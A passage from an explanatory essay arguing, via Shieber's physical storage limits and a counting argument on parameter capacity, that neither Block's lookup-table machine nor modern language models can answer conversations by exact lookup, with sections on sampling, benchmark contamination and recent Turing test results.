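The argument then takes four steps.

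1. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of likely inputs, so after *n* bits the table needs replies to about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them.
2. Every reply takes up at least one bit of storage, so a store of *B* bits holds at most *B* replies.
3. The table can therefore cover the conversation only while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is no larger than *B*, which means that *n* can be at most log<sub>2</sub>(*B*).
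4. Doubling the store therefore adds one bit to the conversation, or about a fifth of a word.

Allowing one bit per reply is generous, because a single bit can only distinguish "yes" from "no". The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate that a human brain can code as much as 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Even with one-bit replies, a table that used all of that capacity would cover only about 50 bits of conversation, or ten words. People hold much longer conversations, so they must be doing something other than looking up complete replies.

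### A table as large as the universe

To find the critical test length, Shieber needed the largest value *B* could have. He allowed one bit for each cube with sides of one Planck length, about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres, which gives 10<sup>105</sup> bits per cubic metre. Storing information in a smaller region would require resolving what happens inside it, and that would take enough energy to collapse the region into a black hole. He calculated that the part of the universe that could have affected a given place since the big bang has a volume of at most 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres. Multiplying this volume by the bits per cubic metre gives 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10<sup>200</sup>, a number 10<sup>16</sup> times larger.

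The base-2 logarithm of 10<sup>200</sup> is about 664, though Shieber uses 670. At one bit per character, that is 670 characters, or roughly 140 words, which a person speaking at 200 words a minute would say in about 40 seconds. In Block's hour-long test, the judge types fifty sentences of twenty words each. A table that used up the entire universe would cover only about the first seven.

Errors in the physics make little difference to this result. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber allowed, the table could still cover conversations of only about 800 words.

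The entropy of English matters more, because halving it doubles the number of characters the table can cover. Language models now provide an independent check on Shannon's figure. Zhong and colleagues gave 925 Reddit stories to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The average uncertainty was about 3.7 bits per token, which agrees with Shannon's one bit per character, since a token is three or four characters long. An older estimate by Cover and King, which *LLMZip* (2023) cites as an upper bound, is 1.3 bits per character. Any figure above one bit makes the critical test length shorter, so only a lower one could let the table cover a longer test.

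There is some evidence for a lower entropy per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that web text keeps getting easier to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text. The improvement continued out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off. Under one explanation they consider, the remaining uncertainty must be less than half a bit per character. At half a bit, Shieber's 670 bits would cover about 270 words. That is an overestimate, because the extra predictability depends on thousands of characters of earlier text, and a 270-word conversation is too short to provide them.

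Shieber's word counts are a better measure than his times, which assume a judge who talks quickly and without a break. Only the judge's words make the tree branch, so a machine that did half the talking would make the conversation about twice as long. Turing's judge also types. At 40 words a minute, the judge would need three and a half minutes to type 140 words, and with equally slow replies the whole exchange could last seven. That is longer than the five minutes of questioning in Turing's well-known prediction about computers at the end of the century. However, the 140-word figure is already based on a table larger than the universe.

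### Why smaller parts don't help

If matter were infinitely divisible, as Block suggested it might be, there would be no upper limit on the information that fits into a given space, and no calculation of this kind would work. He pointed out that supposedly elementary particles keep turning out to have parts, and he imagined creatures the size of electrons who would make the recordings for us. Shieber's estimate of 10<sup>184</sup> bits does not rule out infinite divisibility, because it assumes that a Planck-sized cube can hold at most one bit.

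Under the holographic bound, a limit from research on quantum gravity, the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. Storing information takes energy, and a region with too much energy collapses into a black hole. The limit is the same whatever the records are made of, so even if matter could be divided into smaller and smaller parts without end, a space the size of a human head could hold only a limited number of distinguishable records.

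The bound for the whole universe is about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, which is enough for a table of 80-word conversations. The physicist Seth Lloyd reached the same number by counting the possible quantum states of the universe. His figure drops to 10<sup>90</sup> if gravity stores no information. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) presents a shorter version of the argument that starts from 10<sup>120</sup> and adds 80 orders of magnitude for safety, which also gives 10<sup>200</sup>.

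Shieber calls the holographic bound a pure principle of physics, like relativity. The comparison is generous, since physicists have tested relativity many times but have no direct test of the bound. Even so, Block could no longer say, as he could in his 1981 reply, that nothing in physics rules out his machine. He would have to argue that a well-supported theoretical limit is wrong. He partly anticipated the problem in that reply, where he admitted that for some length of test the machine might be so large that any addition would make it collapse into a black hole.

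### Getting the reply back in time

Nobody could use a table the size of the universe, because a reply stored a billion light years away would take a billion years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, included this delay in the calculation.

He began by repeating the earlier estimate with more exact figures. Speech at 200 words a minute and five bits a word carries 16.7 bits per second. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, with one bit in every Planck-sized cube, the critical test length is 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, its radius would be ten times larger and its volume a thousand times larger. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which adds ten bits to the conversation, equal to two words or 0.6 seconds of speech.

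But in a test of 36.6 seconds, the machine can't use any record more than 36.6 light-seconds away, because no signal from it would arrive before the end. A sphere of that radius holds enough replies for a test of only 27.2 seconds. The shorter test shrinks the usable sphere again, and after another round or two the limit settles at 27.1 seconds. This limit depends on the speed of light, the density of storage and the rate at which people talk, but no longer on the age of the universe.

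The table gives Shieber's results for several kinds of store.

| Store | Limit on storage | Critical test length |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Everything a signal can arrive from during the test | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| Everything a signal can arrive from during the test | Surface area | 18.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
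| A sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row describes something engineers might conceivably build. A ball of memory two miles across, storing a terabit (a trillion bits) per cubic centimetre, could hold a complete table for about 94 bits of conversation, or 19 words. Some memory cards already store data more densely, but making the whole ball a hundred times denser would add only 0.4 seconds of conversation. Shieber concludes that the limit is too short to be compatible with the idea of a Turing test.

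### Physical limits and the concept of intelligence

These calculations show that Block's machine could not exist, because no physical object can store a reply to everything a judge is likely to say over more than a few sentences. Block's suggestions for saving space don't change that unless they turn the machine into something other than a table. Applying the result to a particular machine requires another argument, because a judge sees only a few conversations and has to infer that the machine could have handled the rest. Shieber bases that argument on random sampling.

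Shieber's argument does not affect Block's claim about the concept of intelligence. He accepts that the machine is conceivable and that Block is "right in principle", but argues that good conversation is still sufficient evidence of intelligence if we consider only machines that could exist and accept a tiny chance of error.

Block anticipated part of this objection. A critic might say that the link between sensible conversation and intelligence is a law of human psychology, not part of the meaning of "intelligence". Such a law doesn't have to hold in every conceivable world, so it might seem that an impossible machine couldn't refute it. Block answers that the limits on storage come from physics. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, physics would be different, but human psychology might be just the same. There could also be a world with our psychology and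 enough room for the table, and the supposed law would be false there. This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't help explain how an actual machine produces its replies, because that machine has to obey our physics.

Another option is to build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. Shieber does this with what he calls the compact conception, under which an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar amendment and thought that accepting it would concede his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. Shieber replies that a machine's behaviour can still show that it meets such a condition. If it keeps talking sensibly past the critical test length, it isn't using a complete table.

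Block also doubted that avoiding the explosion was enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no table, and the same equipment could run for an hour or a decade. Block thought it would only be calculating those paths, not doing philosophy, even if it typed what you would type. Far fewer people will agree with him here than about the string-searcher. He later told Shieber that a related passage, about a robot that works from a description of someone's psychology, went too far. But if he is right about the particle computer, an argument from the table's size does not exclude it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same objection to the physical argument, that ruling out the table does not rule out every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

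## The counting argument applied to language models

Shieber's limit of about 140 words applies to a table as large as the universe. The parameters of even a very large language model fit on a few hard disks, so a table inside one would run out of room after far fewer words. Language model builders ran into this problem decades before chatbots existed, because the first statistical language models were tables.

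### When language models were tables

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. A program builds the model by counting how often each word follows each short sequence of words in a large body of text and storing the counts in a table. Claude Shannon published samples of such output in 1948. In one, each word was chosen based only on the word before it, and the text begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The psychologists Miller and Selfridge later produced samples based on sequences of five words, such as "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". Longer sequences make the output more like English, but each extra word multiplies the number of possible entries by the size of the vocabulary.

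In 1963 George Miller, whose estimate of the number of English sentences Block used, and the linguist Noam Chomsky worked out how many word sequences a realistic model would have to handle. *Finitary Models of Language Users* uses a sentence that begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and ends "are from California". The seventeenth word, "are", has to agree with the second, "people". A model that gets this right from a table must keep track of at least 15 words at a time. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>45</sup> possible sequences of that length.

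Miller and Chomsky then tried to make the idea workable by replacing words with grammatical categories. If about four categories can follow at any point, the number of sequences drops to 4<sup>15</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>9</sup>. They still thought it absurd that a child could learn a billion values "in a childhood lasting only 10<sup>8</sup> seconds". They objected to the learning as much as the storage, since a learner has to meet a sequence several times to estimate what usually follows it. A billion parameters is no longer many for a language model, but a table with 10<sup>45</sup> entries is still impossible.

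Forty years later, the same combinatorial explosion motivated the kind of language model we use now. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) observed that a sentence a model encounters in use will probably differ from every sentence in its training text. N-gram models handled such sentences by joining very short sequences they had stored. A complete table was impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10<sup>50</sup> ten-word sequences, and Bengio and colleagues noted that a model might need nearly that many parameters.

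Their alternative was a neural network that learns to represent each word by a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers, so a training sentence about a cat asleep in a kitchen also affects the network's predictions about a dog asleep in a hall and a huge number of other sentences.

Today's models descend from this design, so nobody builds them as tables, but training could still turn a network into the equivalent of one. Yetman quotes the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, who hold that when experience changes neural machines, it "rewires them to implement a new look-up table".

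### The argument in four steps

The counting argument is meant to show that a language model can't be such a table, because it couldn't store all the entries.

1. The model can store at most *C* bits.
2. To answer a set of prompts by exact lookup, the model needs at least one stored entry, and so at least one bit, for each prompt in the set.
3. The model answers well across a set that contains far more than *C* prompts.
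4. So the model is not using exact lookup across that set.

The conclusion applies to the set as a whole, so a model could still look up some of the answers. If *C* is 3.6 trillion bits and the set contains 10<sup>20</sup> prompts, for example, the model could store answers to at most one prompt in 28 million. Those prompts could include the questions people ask most often.

The second premise follows from the definition of exact lookup, which finds an answer only when the input matches an entry. "When was she born?" and "What is her date of birth?" therefore need separate entries. A system that found one stored answer from either wording would have to treat the two questions as equivalent, which exact lookup does not do.

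The third premise is the hardest to establish because nobody can test a model on trillions of prompts, so anyone who accepts it is inferring it from a much smaller sample. The first premise is easier to establish because researchers can measure what a model stores.

### How many bits a parameter holds

The safest value for *C* is the size of the file that contains the parameters. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, no training method can put more than 16 bits of information into it. A model with a trillion such parameters can hold at most 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. This limit follows from arithmetic, but experiments suggest that models use much less capacity.

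Memorization is hard to measure because a model can give a correct answer without having stored it. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2<sup>100</sup> may have memorized it or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to work out. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2<sup>11</sup>, a token carries 11 bits of information and a string carries 704.

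After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits someone who had the model would still need to write down the strings. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, that token takes one bit instead of 11. The total saving over all the strings is the amount of information the model has stored. They then used more and more strings until the saving stopped growing. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. That is the content of some 36,000 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over many networks was between 3.5 and 3.6.

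Facts take up more space than this suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Each person's details, not counting the name, come to about 47 bits, based on the number of options for each attribute. The models stored about two bits of these facts per parameter when the training text repeated every fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when it repeated every fact 100 times.

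Allen-Zhu and Li therefore estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real training text is less favourable than the text they used. When they mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, though repeating the useful facts more often recovered most of the loss.

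One recent result seems at first to break the pattern. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The number of facts a network could memorize grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses for each token. A network of width 19 memorized 49,920 facts with only 4,617 parameters in its main part. Those parameters cannot hold all the information, because each would have to contain about 150 bits.

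This is because the network also has a list of 19 numbers for every subject, object and relation. Those lists contain about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, the larger datasets came to just over two bits per parameter.

The lowest estimate comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which repeats Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels instead of random strings.

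| Study | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, with 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, with 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 repetitions | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 repetitions | 1 |
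| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

The number depends on the material and the training, but capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits hardly increases capacity. The relation between capacity and parameters is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts a model can recall to estimate its size when the developer keeps that secret.

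These measurements don't quite prove the first premise. Training may not find the best way to pack information into the parameters, so Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on capacity, while the counting argument needs an upper bound. Their capacity experiments also stopped at about 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger. A cautious reader can use the size of the model's file as the upper bound instead, which makes almost no difference to the argument.

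### A table of eight-word prompts

A model with a trillion parameters that stores 3.6 bits in each can hold 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or roughly 2<sup>42</sup>. As in Shieber's calculation, each character of English roughly doubles the number of likely texts, so a complete table of this size would cover likely prompts of about 42 characters, or eight words.

"Why does bread go stale in the fridge?" has eight words. If the user adds "and how should I store it instead", the prompt has fifteen. There are more than ten billion times as many likely prompts of fifteen words as of eight, and the table no longer comes close to covering them. People regularly send chatbots prompts of several hundred words.

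Even eight words is an overestimate, because the table again allows only one bit for each reply. The rate of one bit per character also assumes that the reader has already seen plenty of text, and the opening words of a message are harder to predict. Using all 16 bits of every parameter would raise the estimate, but only by two characters per prompt.

Another way to count doesn't depend on the entropy of English. Model vocabularies generally contain between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). With 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token strings, about 35 times the number of bits in the trillion-parameter model. A model therefore can't contain a list of its outputs even for three-token inputs. But most of these strings are gibberish, and nobody could say what a good reply would be, so they don't help with the third premise.

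Sums avoid this problem because each has one right answer. There are 8.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers. A model that could add any pair would answer more than 20 times as many prompts as it had bits, so exact lookup could account for less than a twentieth of its correct answers.

### Prompts, training text and capacity

The counting argument compares the number of prompts with the model's capacity. People often confuse it with a comparison between the size of the training text and that capacity. Morris and colleagues use the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens and released in 2024. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its eight billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If a token carries about 3.7 bits, as Zhong and colleagues found for online stories, the training text contains about 55 trillion bits, or about 1,900 times the model's capacity.

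Llama 3 8B therefore cannot have memorized all its training text, even if much of that text was repetitive, but it could have memorized any particular part of it. At five bits per word, a novel of 100,000 words takes up half a million bits. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, has room for about 250 billion bits, or half a million novels if it stored nothing else. The capacity figures are therefore consistent with the evidence that some models have memorized whole books.

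Training a model on more text than it can memorize seems to push it towards generalization. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with real web text, carefully removing duplicates. When the collection was very small, a model could always complete a training passage from its first half. As the collection approached the model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse, but they improved rapidly once the collection exceeded that capacity. With large collections, the model completed training passages hardly more often than passages it had never seen, which suggests that it was predicting rather than recalling them. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads to generalization.

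The counting argument is good evidence about what training tends to do, but it doesn't show how a model produces a particular answer. A model that kept only a small fraction of its training text could still be taking that answer from the text it kept.

The counting argument can also compare the possible prompts with the training text. A text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different three-token strings, so at least 88% of the 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible strings never occur in it. Even a model with unlimited storage couldn't look up entries for those strings, because its training never supplied them.

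When researchers choose the training data themselves, the most direct way to rule out exact lookup is to test the model on something they left out. This is much harder with a commercial model, since outsiders rarely know what the developer trained it on. The counting argument works without this information, because it relies on there being too many prompts for the model to have stored them all.

### When the model can search the web

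Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer, so an answer could be stored outside their parameters. For these chatbots, *C* has to include everything they can consult, such as web pages, files and databases.

Giving the model web search weakens the counting argument only a little. If the outside storage were a million times larger than the model's own, it would add about 20 to the base-2 logarithm of the total storage, and the complete table would cover prompts of about 12 words instead of eight. Search matters much more when judging whether a prompt is new, because somebody may have recently posted the same question online and received a good answer. A tester who wants to know what the model can do by itself should turn search off.

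Text in the prompt raises a similar problem. If a user pastes in a manual and asks a question about it, the model may be able to copy the answer. A calculator, however, doesn't contain a list of stored answers. A model that sends 4,817 × 96 to a calculator isn't looking up the answer, but the calculator does the multiplication.

### From the same premise to opposite conclusions

The idea that no system could store enough replies first entered the debate about modern language models as a reason to expect them to fail. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to the messages between A and B, two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands,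 but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

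They then asked whether the octopus could escape detection if it had listened for long enough. They claimed it would need infinitely many stored pairs, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. They allowed that memorized pairs might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection, but they expected any system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

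Language models don't have enough storage to hold a reply to every possible message, so models that reply well to new messages can hardly be relying on stored pairs. Yetman reaches the same conclusion from experiments in which models did well on inputs that researchers had withheld from training.

Even the prompts that fit in a context window are far too many to store, so neither side's argument requires infinitely many pairs.

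The weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the premise that storing pairs is the only option. The octopus in their thought experiment does something else when it handles a message about coconuts and rope like earlier messages about mangos and nails. The success of current models also counts against that premise, but it doesn't refute their main claim. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. On their view, a system could work out its replies without stored pairs and still have no access to that relation. Their argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, while developers now train most chatbots further on human ratings and often on images.

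### Goldstein and Levinstein's reply

The worry about memorization also comes up in the debate about whether language models have minds. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, considers the objection that models store the answers to a vast number of questions and extend them to new ones with shallow shortcuts. Whether this matters depends on what representing the world requires. Stored answers are enough if an internal state only has to carry information, but memorization could rule out representation if representing the world requires reasoning with a model of it.

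One experiment they cite against the objection is by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorized its training sums, getting them all right but doing badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and did well on the other sums too. The memorized answers then disappeared from the network.

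The network had already stored all its training sums, so lack of space can't explain this change in any simple way. Exact lookup may therefore be the wrong explanation even where the counting argument doesn't apply.

Their other example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein make a small counting argument here, that the game has far too many possible positions for a network to memorize, but they rely more on a test with new games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one. The network played games with that opening just as well as the rest. Yetman reports that 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for a network trained on all four openings.

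These experiments show convincingly that such networks can do more than repeat their training data. But both networks were small and learned a single task from data that the researchers controlled, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein have weaker evidence for their other conclusion, that language models "do not simply use shallow heuristics". They report research suggesting that the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Such rules are not a lookup table, but they are close to what critics mean by shallow heuristics.

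## From a sample of good answers to a general ability

The evidence that a model can answer more prompts than it can store comes from samples small enough for it to store easily. A large evaluation might use 10,000 prompts. If each prompt and its answer take 5,000 bits to store, the whole set takes 50 million bits, and a trillion-parameter model could store about 70,000 such sets.

Shieber faced the same problem with the Turing test. A machine could pass by luck, since even one that types random characters has a tiny chance of producing an hour of good conversation. His solution comes from theoretical computer science.

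### Proof by repeated questioning

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, the checker asks unpredictable questions that only someone with the claimed knowledge or ability could keep answering correctly, rather than just checking reasoning that someone else has written out.

Shieber's example involves two large networks of dots joined by lines. Peter claims that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one network into the other. Victoria can't check this directly because the comparison would take her too long, so she secretly picks one network by tossing a coin, shuffles its dots and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ in structure, Peter can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network could have come from either, and he can only guess. He has a one in two chance of guessing right in one round, but only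 about a one in a million chance of guessing right in twenty rounds in a row. Victoria never becomes certain, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in a similar way, as an analogy and not a formal proof. He compares everything a judge might type to a dartboard, and the part the machine can handle to a red region of unknown size on that board. A player throws darts at random, with every point equally likely to be hit. If three out of four darts land in the red, the region could still be fairly small, since a board that is only half red gives at least three hits in four throws almost a third of the time. But a half-red board would give 75 or more hits in 100 throws only about once in 3.5 million tries.

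Shieber makes this exact by saying that an agent has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible series of inputs, including those nobody will ever try. The tester draws *k* series at random and passes the agent if it does well on more than 75% of them. An agent without the capacity fails on at least half of all possible series, so its expected number of failures is at least *k*/2, but it passes only if it has fewer than *k*/4. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability that a random count falls far below its expected value, the chance that such an agent passes is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>.

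| Number of tests | Chance that an agent without the capacity passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | Less than 1 in 500 |
| 300 | Less than about 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 1,000 | Less than about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> |

For 300 tests, Shieber gives a bound of 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, which doesn't match his formula. The error is harmless because the exact chance is much smaller than both this figure and the one from the formula.

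These are the odds that an incapable agent passes, which differ from the odds that an agent that passed is incapable. If nearly all candidates were incapable, a fair number of them could still pass at odds of 1 in 500, but at 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> the distinction hardly matters.

Someone who thinks half is too low a standard can raise it. With a capacity threshold of 80% and a pass mark of 90%, the chance of error after a thousand tests is still below 1 in 70 billion. A stricter standard only requires more tests, as long as people would comfortably meet it.

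### Storing the sample and storing the space

Suppose a tester holds 1,000 conversations and types 100 words in each. At five bits per word, and with replies of the same length, the transcripts would take up about 125 kilobytes, less than most photographs. But there are about 10<sup>150</sup> likely ways to type 100 words of English, and a table that covered only half of them would need more than 10<sup>149</sup> entries. Doubling the length of the conversations would double the size of the transcripts but raise the number of likely inputs to about 10<sup>300</sup>.

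Shieber's argument needs both sampling and the physical limits on storage. The tester sees only the transcripts, which would fit on any phone, so the storage limits matter only if the machine could also handle conversations that nobody has held. Once the tester can infer from the sample that the machine would have handled half of the other inputs too, no physically possible table could store enough answers.

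The odds against lookup are even greater for a language model. A table with 2<sup>42</sup> entries, about the most that a trillion-parameter model could hold, would cover roughly one in 10<sup>138</sup> of the likely 100-word prompts, so it would almost never contain one drawn at random. A handful of good, specific answers to such prompts would therefore be overwhelming evidence against exact lookup. The tester would need more answers only to rule out luck and vague stock replies. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the prompts really are random.

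### Common prompts and rare ones

Shieber's bound assumes that the tester draws each test independently and that every possible input is equally likely. Nobody tests a chatbot that way, since most possible strings of characters are gibberish and people choose what to type for their own reasons.

A tester can instead draw at random from the prompts that users send. The bound still holds, but it now applies to half of the traffic rather than half of the possible prompts. If a thousand popular questions made up 80% of the traffic, a table with answers to just those questions would probably pass the test but fail on almost everything else a person could ask.

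Real prompts do repeat, though much less than that. Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines 197,217 single-turn conversations from it. Removing duplicates eliminated 20% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in the most repetitive month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. The site attracts developers, who like to try well-known puzzles such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", so other chatbots may get a different mix of prompts. Software also causes some repetition. *GORGO* (2026) compares the openings of prompts in two public chat logs. Different users shared 28% of this text in WildChat, mostly because of common templates, and 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

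Similar prompts are much more common than identical ones. *TweakLLM* (2025) stored half of each of these two logs and searched it using the other half. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 68% of the new prompts had a stored neighbour with a similarity score above 0.8, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. In WildChat, 40% did. Exact lookup can't use neighbours that are only similar, and their answers may be wrong for the new prompt, as with "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", which differ by one word.

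Web searches include both common queries and many rare ones. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) analysed a stream of queries in which 30% had no paraphrase elsewhere, so no stored reply could have served them. Among queries with at least 20 versions in the stream, 96% could reuse an earlier reply. Stored replies could serve 76% of queries with eight or more words but only 57% of those with five, although a count of possible prompts would suggest that longer queries repeat less. The number of possible prompts is therefore a poor guide to what people type, at least for something as short as a search query.

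All these logs are tiny compared with the text a language model trains on, so they probably understate how many of the prompts it receives were already in that text. But even if a model had stored good answers to 40% of the prompts people send, it would need some other way to answer the rest. If it answered 90 out of 100 randomly chosen prompts well, and 40 of the 100 were in its store, it must have handled 50 of the other 60 without a stored answer. A tester can also discard the common prompts before drawing the sample, or change the details of well-known problems, so that the score depends on the rare cases.

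### Secret questions and cooked demos

A test works only if the machine's makers don't know the questions in advance, just as Victoria's coin tosses would prove nothing if Peter could see them. Public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, often fail this condition because of data contamination.

Even knowing roughly what the questions will be like can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave three copies of a small model further training that differed only in how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena. It then compared each copy's answers to 500 other Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with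 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The model may have learned what Arena users like without storing any answers, so this isn't evidence of exact lookup. But anyone who treated the Arena score as a random sample of the model's abilities would have wrongly inferred a large general improvement.

Shieber describes a more deliberate version, which researchers call the "cooked demo". A presenter asks only the kinds of questions that the program handles well. The audience sees a fluent conversation, but nobody else can tell from the transcript how narrow the questions were. Shieber concludes that the only way to be sure is to ask the questions yourself, and says many researchers in his field have learned to distrust published transcripts for this reason.

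The tester also has to prevent the machine from getting outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

Human judges break the rule about independent draws, because they choose each question in light of the last answer. Shieber points out that this can make errors much rarer, since a judge who spots a weakness can press on it. But a judge who sticks to pleasantries makes the test easier than random questions would. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms for the two styles, "aggressive probing" and "friendly conversation", and argues that whether a model passes depends largely on which kind of judge asks the questions.

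### The Turing tests that language models have passed

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that people often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. The same paper describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players facing a model identified it correctly in 60% of games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a more controlled version, in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time after five minutes, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for the keyword program ELIZA.

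Turing's own game is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. Some models got only brief instructions, while others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After 1,023 games, Jones and Bergen ran a second study with 15-minute conversations. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

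| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5, with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. All the models with a persona passed by that standard, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it played against.

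Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because its training data contains much less Finnish than English. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a person. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. There were too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the results show no sign of one. Judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were wrong more often than right.

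### Lookup, small talk and humanlikeness

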